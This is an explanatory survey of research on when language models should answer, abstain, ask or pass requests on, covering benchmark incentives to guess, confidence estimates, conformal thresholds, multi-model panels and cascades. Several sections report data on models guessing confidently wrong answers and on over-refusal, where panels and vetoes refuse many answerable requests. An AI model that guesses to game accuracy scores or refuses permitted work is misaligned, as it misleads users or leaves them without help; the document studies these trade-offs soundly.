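Most tests of language models measure the share of questions answered correctly. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so the threshold for answering is zero and a guess raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues first made this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which compares models to students who guess in exams. They imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never invents anything. Their Model B is similar but guesses whenever A would abstain, and it gets the higher accuracy.

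The version that *Nature* published in 2026 gives results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and refused the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. A model that refused every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

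Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. But its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. The argument is that developers end up with models that guess because they choose training data and methods partly by such scores.

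The same article separately explains where the errors start. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from any pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, one should expect it to invent at least 20% of birthdays after initial training. Later training could teach it to abstain in these cases, but accuracy scores discourage that. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

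The proposed remedy is an "open rubric", in which the question itself states how the test scores errors and refusals. Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and refuses if it judges that its answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a stated rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors, including zero.

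The safeguard works differently when the penalty is zero. Refusing then has no benefit, so the model picks the better of its two answers, and the gain comes from having a second attempt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so stating a threshold does not ensure that a model follows it.

The arithmetic makes the incentive clear, but the article doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. The release of GPT-5-mini shows that a developer will sometimes release a model that refuses often and scores lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold, and that the harm from an error varies with the request. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Their three categories leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

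A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), extends the argument beyond benchmarks to reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and to language models that grade other models. If these graders give higher scores to confident and detailed replies, training will favour made-up answers.

### Where the confidence comes from

The formula requires p, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On multiple-choice questions, Salem and colleagues rescale the options' probabilities to sum to one, then use the probability of the chosen option. Estimating p is harder for free text, because a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital", which makes each phrase look less likely than the answer they both express.

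Repeated sampling avoids this by comparing whole answers. With self-consistency, the confidence is the share of samples that agree. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, using a second model to check whether one answer implies the other. If qᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Ten samples that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. If they split by meaning into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is about 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. A system refuses when the entropy is too high. Sampling also works for closed models that reveal only their text. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) points out that a team using such a model must use the samples alone to decide whether to keep an answer.

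*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to decide both when to stop and when to refuse. It estimates the gap between the most common answer and the runner-up, stops early if the gap is clearly large, and refuses if the remaining samples are unlikely to make one answer the clear leader. In a test with Qwen2.5 7B on a small set of questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, a majority vote of 16 samples was right on 73.8% of the questions. BARS answered half of the questions and was right on 82.5% of those.

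Per 100 questions, BARS therefore gave about 32.5 fewer right answers than the vote and about 17.5 fewer wrong ones. With V = 1 and r = 0, that trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.9, which means a threshold of about 0.65. To reach 73.8% overall, the vote must have solved at least nearly half of the questions BARS refused, although Liu and colleagues describe them as ones that the model could not solve.

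A system can also ask the model how confident it is, as Setiawan and Şenol do. This is easy, but the model's stated confidence can be far from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

Other estimates are often overconfident too. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and overconfidence was worst where they made the most errors. A designer who derives a threshold of 0.75 from the formula therefore has to find out how often answers with a given raw score are right before applying the threshold. Whether confidence falls when a question is unanswerable is a separate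 matter.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between samples shows that a model is consistent. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and no entropy threshold will make it refuse. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, called such answers "confidently wrong" and tested how much they matter.

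They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). For each question they drew ten samples to compute semantic entropy, which they compared with a correctness probe. The probe is a simple statistical model trained on labelled examples to predict from the answering model's internal state whether its answer will be right. It uses the state just before the model starts to answer, so the system can decide to refuse without generating any text.

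On TriviaQA, the better signal depended on the model.

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe | AUROC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. The probe often rated the wrong ones as riskier than the right ones, which explains why adding it helped.

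A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate at a strict threshold. AUROC is calculated from every pair of right and wrong answers, while the error rate at a strict threshold depends on the few answers that look safest, which include confidently wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues therefore set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured how far the actual rates were from them. With semantic entropy, the average gap was 8.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 10.9 on BioASQ. It was 41.1 on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, though some of that gap reflects a scoring convention for systems that refused everything. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy methods could not reach a 15% error rate without refusing nearly every question.

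Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. Their results support this strongly for average token probability, the signal that takes the least compute. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe raised its AUROC from 0.646 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.662 to 0.726 on BioASQ. The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy, whose average AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. With only 150 test questions per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. The experiment shows that entropy misses some errors, but not that the probe reliably catches them. It also leaves open whether larger models fail in the same way.

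### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A designer can choose the threshold from test results instead of interpreting the raw score. The system answers a set of questions with known answers, and the designer picks the most permissive threshold at which the error rate among the questions it would still answer meets the target. Phillips and colleagues did this with 150 calibration questions per model and dataset. But a threshold may meet the target on 150 questions by luck and miss it on later ones.

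Conformal methods add a safety margin, using graded examples to bound the error rate on future requests without assumptions about how the model works. In an early application to refusals, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had a model judge how similar its own sampled answers were, then chose the refusal rule to limit the rate of hallucination.

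The version that Kotte describes, conformal risk control, works like this:

1. The designer chooses a target error rate α and an acceptable chance δ that the procedure fails.
2. The system drafts and scores an answer to each calibration question, and the designer marks the drafts right or wrong.
3. For each candidate threshold, starting with the strictest, the designer takes the error rate R among the n answers that pass and adds a margin: R + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
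4. The search continues while this total is at most α and stops at the first failure. The last threshold to pass becomes the refusal threshold.

With α = 10% and δ = 10%, the margin for 1,000 answered questions is about 3.9 points, so the observed error rate can be at most about 6.1%. For 200 answered questions, the margin is about 8.7 points and the observed error rate can be at most about 1.3%. Other formulas give smaller margins, but in every case a designer with few graded examples has to accept more refusals.

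If the procedure finds a threshold, the chance that the true error rate among answered requests exceeds α is at most δ. This guarantee applies to the average over requests, so a particular answer may be much less reliable. Some conformal methods return a set of possible answers that should contain a right one. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier methods of this kind assumed that enough sampling would always produce an acceptable answer. That assumption is unrealistic for open-ended questions, so *SAFER* lets the system abstain at the sampling stage.

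### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same population as the calibration questions. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate without refusals was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusted the threshold after each graded answer also missed it in 14 of 16, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. A system calibrated on requests with complete files could fail the same way when users start leaving files out.

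Even when the population stays the same, an average can hide a group of requests with a much higher error rate. Suppose that 80% of the answered requests are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 10%, so the system meets a 10% target despite its errors on the hard requests. If hard requests later make up half of the total, the overall rate rises to 17.5%. Requests with missing context could easily be such a high-error group.

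Salem and colleagues observed this with science exam questions. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions after calibration, a single threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. To fix this, they set a threshold for each group and one for all requests together, and divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among these thresholds. The system applies the most specific threshold that the answer passes.

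In a test without a change in the mix, the remedy removed the violations for two of three models, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's error rate dropped to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, so the system was refusing many requests it could have answered within the limit. The designer also has to know the groups in advance and have enough graded examples of each.

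### The share a weak model must refuse

Some refusals are unavoidable even with perfect confidence scores. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and let q be the share of requests it answers after setting a threshold. The wrong drafts are either among the answers, where they make up at most α of the total, or among the refusals, where at best every draft is wrong. So

μ ≤ αq + (1 − q)

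which means that the share of refusals, 1 − q, must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the earlier example, 24 of the 100 drafts were wrong. To reach an error rate of 10%, a system would have to refuse at least 15.6% of the requests, and that would be enough only if every refused draft was wrong. With the 85% threshold, the system reached 10% but refused 60% of the requests. The extra 44 points arose because its confidence scores separated right from wrong drafts imperfectly.

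Kotte calculates this minimum for real models. On a test of finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters also had an error rate of 24%, so its minimum is the same 15.6%. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42%, so its minimum is 35.6%. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions that the models answered without passages to read, five models were wrong 80.4% of the time on average and would have to refuse at least 78.2% of requests.

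Better confidence scores can bring a system closer to the minimum but not below it. A designer can lower the minimum only by accepting a higher error rate or by getting more drafts right, with a stronger model or with context that the first attempt lacked.

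## The view that several models should decide together

A model's confidence in an answer comes from the same training as the answer, so an error learned in training can distort both. A third view is that a system should therefore have other models examine an answer, and should refuse the task if they object to the answer or cannot agree.

### The case for a second opinion

Suppose a model has learned the room 404 myth as fact. If the system prompts it to check the answer "CERN", it will probably confirm it based on the same false information. A second model with different training may identify the story as a myth, or at least give a different answer that alerts the system to a problem.

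Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* that models are poor judges of their own text because they hallucinate and favour what they already believe. They also point out that the stronger single-model methods need questions with known answers to train a checker or set a threshold, and may then work badly on other kinds of question. When they trained a model to refuse and then changed the dataset or the model, the accuracy of its decisions fell by up to 33.8%. Having other models review the text does not require questions with known answers.

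More recent experiments suggest that different models contribute different information. *The Value of Variance* (2026), a study of debates between models, found that groups from several model families were generally more accurate at the start than groups of copies of one model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considered both how consistent one model's answers were and how much they differed from other models' answers. With 90% of requests answered, this raised selective accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points on HotpotQA and on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. The gain depends on the models failing on different requests, because models that make the same error will agree with each other.

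### Cooperate and Compete

Feng and colleagues proposed two procedures. In Cooperate, the other models act as reviewers:

1. The first model answers the question.
2. Three reviewers each write feedback on the answer. In one version, the reviewers are other models. In the other, the first model plays all three parts. It writes a passage of background knowledge from a different field each time, then reviews the answer with that passage in front of it.
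3. A judge model reads the question, the answer and the feedback, then accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, the system refuses.

In Compete, the other models try to change the first model's mind:

1. The first model answers the question.
2. Other models produce three alternative answers, each with a passage about it.
3. The first model answers the question again three times, each time after reading one of the passages.
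4. If its answer changes in at least two of the three attempts, the system refuses.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia. If it still answers "Canberra" after reading passages about Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the system gives the answer. If two of the passages change its answer, the system treats the model's original confidence as too weak.

Compete measures how firmly a model holds an answer, so a false answer will pass the test if the model holds it firmly. The method also suits answers from memory better than answers from documents. A model meant to rely on the passages it receives should change its answer when a passage contradicts it, and Setiawan's small models often did so even when the passage was false. Compete could cause many false refusals in models that change their answers this readily.

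### What the first tests found

Feng and colleagues tested both procedures with Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct version), which are now several generations old. They used four question sets, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), chains of linked facts (Knowledge Crosswords), common sense (HellaSwag) and propaganda techniques in news articles. They compared the procedures with eleven other methods, including thresholds on token probabilities, trained checkers, prompts for self-review and agreement between samples.

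Either Cooperate or Compete had the highest selective accuracy in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Feng and colleagues also report improvements in abstain accuracy of up to 19.3% over the strongest alternative. Abstain accuracy is the share of all questions that the system either answers correctly or refuses when its answer would have been wrong.

Selective accuracy can reward a system for refusing too much. On MMLU with ChatGPT, Compete had a selective accuracy of 94.7%, the highest of any method, but an abstain accuracy of only 60.2%. A threshold on the agreement between ChatGPT's own samples reached 74.3%. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

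| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Proper refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 61 | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Cooperate, one model in all parts | 54 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| Compete | 32 | 2 | 28 | 38 |

Cooperate gave 7 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones than the threshold on samples. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. Compete gave 22 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than Cooperate, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least roughly two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

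These experiments mainly tested gaps in what the models remembered, not in their context. *Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods, including those based on agreement between models, for mostly ignoring how the evidence supplied to a model affects its answer.

Feng and colleagues ran some tests that come closer to missing context. When they gave Mistral a Wikipedia document with each MMLU question, Compete's abstain accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%, while the accuracy of a threshold on the model's stated confidence fell from 63.9% to 51.2%. On ambiguous questions and questions about elections held after the models' training, Compete refused most often on average. But a model should refuse all of those questions, so they can't be used to measure false refusals.

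Compete also gave some indication of how much a model lacked. The researchers applied it separately to each step of three-step questions. Among questions on which the model failed at least one step and Compete refused at least one, the number of refused steps matched the number of failed steps 73.4% of the time. A system could use this to report a gap in part of a task without refusing the whole task.

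### Tests on newer models

*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested the collaboration method on newer models. One of its datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and some of these questions have no definite answer.

| Model and method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
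| Llama 3.3 70B, plain prompt | 41.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, collaboration | 95.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1, collaboration | 51.2% | 85.0% |

With Llama, collaboration caught nearly all of the unanswerable questions but lost about a quarter of the right answers. With GPT-4.1, it changed little.

Nguyen and colleagues did better with a method that finds several angles on a question and compares the answers a single model gives from each. For example, leading models name Quasimodo as the bell ringer of Notre Dame, but a prompt about history can lead a model to consider real people as well. The system refuses if the answers diverge too much, which it treats as conflict, or if they converge on "I don't know", which it treats as insufficient knowledge. With GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, this method handled 96.4% of unanswerable questions and 90.9% of answerable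 ones correctly. A system may therefore get useful disagreement without a second model. *CausalAbstain* (2025) takes a similar approach by asking one model for feedback in several languages.

*Answering the Wrong Question* retested Cooperate and Compete on four newer models and nine datasets, with less favourable results. Average abstain accuracy was about 56% for Cooperate and 58% for Compete. A simple threshold on token probabilities also reached 56%, and the paper's own method reached 73%. That method has a model reconstruct the question from its reasoning, and refuses if the reconstruction differs too much from what the user asked. However, the retest had one model play every part in Cooperate and Compete, so the results are evidence against having a model review itself in several roles, but not against using models with different knowledge.

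Using different models doesn't guarantee a better result. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that multi-model systems often do worse than repeated samples from one model. Choosing the answer with the highest calibrated confidence improved results by about 3% to 5% on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and science. How a system combines answers can therefore matter as much as which models it uses.

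### Rules for combining warnings

A panel needs a rule for turning its members' warnings into a decision. In an invented example, three models read the same context and each warns if it seems insufficient. Each model catches 70% of insufficient contexts and raises a false alarm on 10% of sufficient ones, and their mistakes are independent. If each of n models has a chance p of warning, the chance that at least m of them warn is

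Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models from n. For a majority of three on insufficient context, this gives 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each rule to 100 requests, 20 of which have insufficient context, assuming that the system would have answered correctly whenever the context was sufficient.

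| Rule | Insufficient contexts caught | False alarms on sufficient contexts | Insufficient contexts missed per 100 requests | False refusals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 70.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Refuse on any warning | 97.3% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 21.7 |
| Refuse if a majority warn | 78.4% | 2.8% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Refuse only if all warn | 34.3% | 0.1% | 13.1 | 0.1 |

The majority rule misses fewer insufficient contexts than a single model and makes fewer false refusals. Refusing whenever any model gives a warning catches about 4 more insufficient contexts per 100 requests than the majority rule, but adds about 19 false refusals. This is worthwhile only if missing an insufficient context does at least about five times as much harm as a false refusal. If half of all requests had insufficient context, it would need to do only about 1.3 times as much harm. The best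 rule therefore depends on how often context is insufficient as well as on how much harm each mistake does.

Real panels gain less because their members' mistakes overlap. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini judge claims against evidence that people had collected. The models could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel labelled the claim "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%, although the correct label was "conflicting".

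Under a majority rule, the panel wrongly chose a side on 18.7% of 150 conflicting claims and on 6 of 35 claims (17%) that lacked evidence. When any member could block a verdict by reporting a conflict, the error rate on conflicting claims fell to 10.0%, but accuracy on 100 clear claims also fell, from 78% to 67%. This veto therefore prevented 13 wrong verdicts on the conflicting claims and lost 11 right ones on the clear claims. A threshold on the panel's average confidence performed about as well, with 10.7% wrong verdicts on conflicting claims and 65% accuracy on clear ones.

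Xu examined 27 of the majority's errors on conflicting claims. In 13, two models had outvoted a third that abstained. In the other 14, all three had chosen the same side, so no rule for combining their votes could have prevented the error.

A majority vote can do worse than the individual models when most of them are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models judged it invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human-labelled feedback to find that four was the best number, so a panel with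 a well-chosen veto loses the advantage of needing no labelled data.

By the formula above, adding votes makes a majority more likely to be right if each vote has a better than even chance of being right, but more likely to be wrong if the chance is below even. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) observed both effects when one model judged the same items repeatedly. On the 80.2% of items where a single vote was usually right, a majority of seven votes was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

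A designer can set a limit on false refusals and then test which rules meet it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested rules under a similar limit on how many correct solutions a checker could reject. Rejecting a solution if any of 16 judgments was negative often broke the limit. Requiring all 16 to be negative usually met it, but caught at most a third of the wrong solutions in one set of tests.

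### Who should hold a veto

The members of all these panels read the same material. When each member sees a different part of the context, the system has to consider what a warning is about as well as how many members give one. In the earlier example of three agents choosing a supplier, if the agent with the prices warns that it lacks delivery dates, the system can disregard the warning because another agent has them. But if the agent with the safety records warns that the cheapest supplier has failed an inspection, no other agent can check this, and a majority vote could override the only member with the relevant evidence.

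It therefore makes sense to give the veto over missing context to a component that can read everything the agents have found. That component should refuse if none of the agents' files contain an essential item, such as the safety records. Each agent should also be able to block an answer that contradicts evidence only it holds, at least until the system has checked that evidence. An agent that merely lacks information should report the gap without blocking the answer. *EARS* (2026) proposes agents that explain why they abstain, which would help a system tell these cases apart.

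Some evidence supports reading warnings instead of only counting them. The judge in Cooperate followed the majority of reviewers on 84.2% of MMLU questions. Feng and colleagues examined ten cases in which it sided with the minority and found that the minority's feedback contained new information in eight of them.

Xu similarly argues for separating the panel that proposes a verdict from a controller that decides whether the system may issue it. If the controller withholds a verdict, the system can search again or pass the case to a person. In Xu's experiment, the controller blocked verdicts when a separate check found mixed evidence or the panel's confidence was too low. The improvement over a confidence threshold alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Because every panel member read the same evidence, the experiment doesn't show how to divide vetoes among members with different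 information.

### When to answer, pass up or refuse

The cheap model in a cascade can answer, pass the request up or refuse, and the best option depends on what the stronger model is likely to achieve. As before, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −3 and a refusal 0, with a cost of 0.05 for calling the stronger model. Suppose now that the stronger model can also refuse. If it answers a share g of the requests it receives, and a share q of those answers are right, passing a request up is worth

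g(q − 3(1 − q)) − 0.05

The figures in this table are invented, but they show why a cascade may need two thresholds.

| Cheap model's confidence | g | q | Value of answering | Value of passing up | Value of refusing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 | Answer |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | Pass up |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | −2.60 | −0.02 | 0 | Refuse |

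At 10% confidence, the stronger model would so rarely produce a usable answer that it isn't worth calling. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) applies similar reasoning by training a simple classifier to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. The system sends a request to the larger model only if that chance is high enough.

A model's low confidence alone doesn't show whether a stronger model can help. A stronger model may succeed with a long contract that a weaker one cannot follow, but if a dog owner has left out the dog's weight, the stronger model lacks it too and may only make a more convincing guess. Checking whether the context is sufficient can help separate these cases. If it is sufficient but the weaker model is unsure, the system can pass the request to the stronger one. If it is insufficient, the system can refuse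 or ask for what is missing. The main exception is a missing fact that the stronger model may know from its training.

The same considerations determine a cascade's error rate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares a two-model cascade with one that passes up the same share of requests at random. If D is 1 when the system passes a request up and 0 otherwise, p is the share passed up, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the small and large models, the cascade's error rate is

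(1 − p)e₁ + pe₂ + Cov(D, large model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong)

The first two terms give the result of random passing. The covariances measure how strongly passing up coincides with each model's errors.

Suppose the small model would be wrong on 30 of 100 requests and the large one on 10, and the system passes 40 requests up to the large one. Choosing those 40 at random would give 22 errors on average. If the 40 include 24 of the small model's errors and 8 of the large model's, the covariances between being passed up and each model being wrong are 0.12 and 0.04. The cascade then makes 14 errors, 6 from the small model and 8 from the large one. Some of those 8 may be on requests that the system should have refused.

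### What early refusal saves

Zellinger and colleagues tested whether the first model in a cascade should be able to refuse. They used 16 pairs of models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families on six benchmarks. For each pair, they compared a cascade in which either model could refuse with one in which only the second could. They chose the thresholds to minimise

P(answered wrongly) + λc × average cost + λa × P(refused)

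where λc and λa express how much the user minds cost and refusals compared with errors. About 300 examples were available for setting the thresholds and about 1,000 for testing.

Early refusal cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while the refusal rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. The main benefit was lower cost, since the error rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.0%. The combined loss, averaged over different weights for cost (λc) and refusals (λa), fell by 2.2%. The gains were largest for users who minded cost a lot and refusals only a little.

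The results varied widely. On XSum, the loss fell by 7.3%, but the refusal rate rose by 11 points. On TriviaQA, the loss rose by 2.0%, perhaps because large models know many facts that small ones lack. The loss on that benchmark rose by 16.9% for the pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Designers should therefore test early refusal with the models their system will use and the requests it will handle.

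Zellinger and colleagues also explain why a small, cheap model doesn't have to predict every refusal. Suppose the large model would refuse 30% of requests, and the small model predicts a fifth of those refusals. If 80% of its predictions are right, the cascade stops 7.5% of all requests early: 6% that the large model would also have refused and 1.5% that it would have answered. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, total cost falls by about 6.75%.

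A system can also treat a refusal as a reason to try again. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) took a model trained to refuse when unsure and sampled it repeatedly until it gave an answer. On a set of logic puzzles, raising the limit from one attempt to 64 cut refusals from 19.5% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, although wrong answers also rose, from 3% to 7%. Logic puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but when a task lacks context, repeated attempts may only give the model more chances to guess.

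### Cost and delay

Consulting several models on every request can be expensive. Feng and colleagues count two calls per question for asking a model to review its own answer, and six for a threshold on five samples. Cooperate takes eight calls when one model does every step. With separate reviewers, it takes two calls to the main model and one to each reviewer. *Answering the Wrong Question* reports that its method needs three prompts and costs less than Cooperate or Compete.

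Counting calls can overstate the expense, because a small model costs much less to run than a large one. Feng and colleagues suggest using a few models with 7 billion parameters to check one with hundreds of billions, which would add little to the total. The reviewers can also work in parallel. If three reviewers take 2, 3 and 5 seconds and the judge takes 3, the review adds 8 seconds instead of 13. A debate takes longer because each round can't start until the previous one ends.

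A cascade avoids most of this expense on easy requests. Its average cost per request is the small model's cost plus the large model's cost multiplied by the share of requests passed to it, and average delay follows the same formula. If the small model takes 1 second, the large one takes 5, and the system passes 40% of requests to the large model, the average delay is 3 seconds. But users whose requests go to the large model wait 6 seconds, 1 second longer than if the system had called it directly. If the system passes on nearly every request, the small model adds cost and delay and saves very little.

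Delays are longest when the last step is a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a cascade that runs from a cheap model to a larger one and then to a human expert. One threshold determines when the cheap model passes a request to the larger one, and others determine when the models abstain and send it to the expert. Abstaining mostly takes up the expert's time, so the designer has to set the thresholds according to how many cases the expert can handle.

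## The view that a system should ask, search or state its assumptions before it refuses

The fourth view is that the system should try to improve the context first, and refuse only if it can't. The other approaches (checking the context, setting a threshold and polling a panel) are ways to judge the context as it stands.

### The case for trying first

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, even when the missing information is easy to get. If the system refuses to name a dose for the dog owner who left out the dog's weight, it avoids a dangerous guess, but the dog still needs its medicine. The system could instead ask what the dog weighs, or search the owner's files for a vet's record. It could state an assumption and answer on that basis, for example that a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg. It could also give a less specific answer that is correct whatever the dog weighs, which is that the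 prescription is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight.

The earlier formula for answering or refusing extends to questions, with the same values of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Suppose the user replies to a share a of the system's questions, the answer is then right with a chance p′, and each question costs the user k in time and annoyance. Asking is worth

a(p′ − 3(1 − p′)) − k

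If a is 80% and p′ is 95%, asking is worth 0.64 − k. When an immediate answer has only a 40% chance of being right, answering is worth −1.4, so asking is the best option as long as k is below 0.64. When an immediate answer has a 90% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.6, so asking is better only if k is below 0.04. A system that is missing a detail should therefore ask only when the reply is likely to change its answer.

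### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI has given its models similar advice since it published the first Model Spec, a description of how it wants them to behave. The default behaviours listed in *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, include "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025 the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate.

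The advice differs for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions. An agent that books travel might choose a seat without asking, but it should be more careful about buying a nonrefundable ticket.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026, reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations,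 memories and other evidence to judge what people want. A model could use a remembered preference to fill in missing context without asking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in practice to the old one.

### Asking for the right fact

A question helps only if it asks for the fact the task needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could find that fact. It describes a task as a set of variables, constraints that link them and a target to work out. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ is 1, so finding y requires x₀, the number she started with.

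Li and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. Asking for the smallest sufficient set, which here is x₀ alone, is most efficient. They distinguish this kind of missing information from ambiguity.

Each incomplete problem in *QuestBench* lacks one fact, and the model picks a question to ask from a list. The researchers removed a necessary number from school mathematics problems, a property of a person from logic puzzles, and part of the starting position from block-stacking puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 91.3% of the mathematics word problems, but only 49.9% of the logic puzzles and 42.3% of the block puzzles. The puzzles contained the information needed to choose correctly, since a simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the block puzzles.

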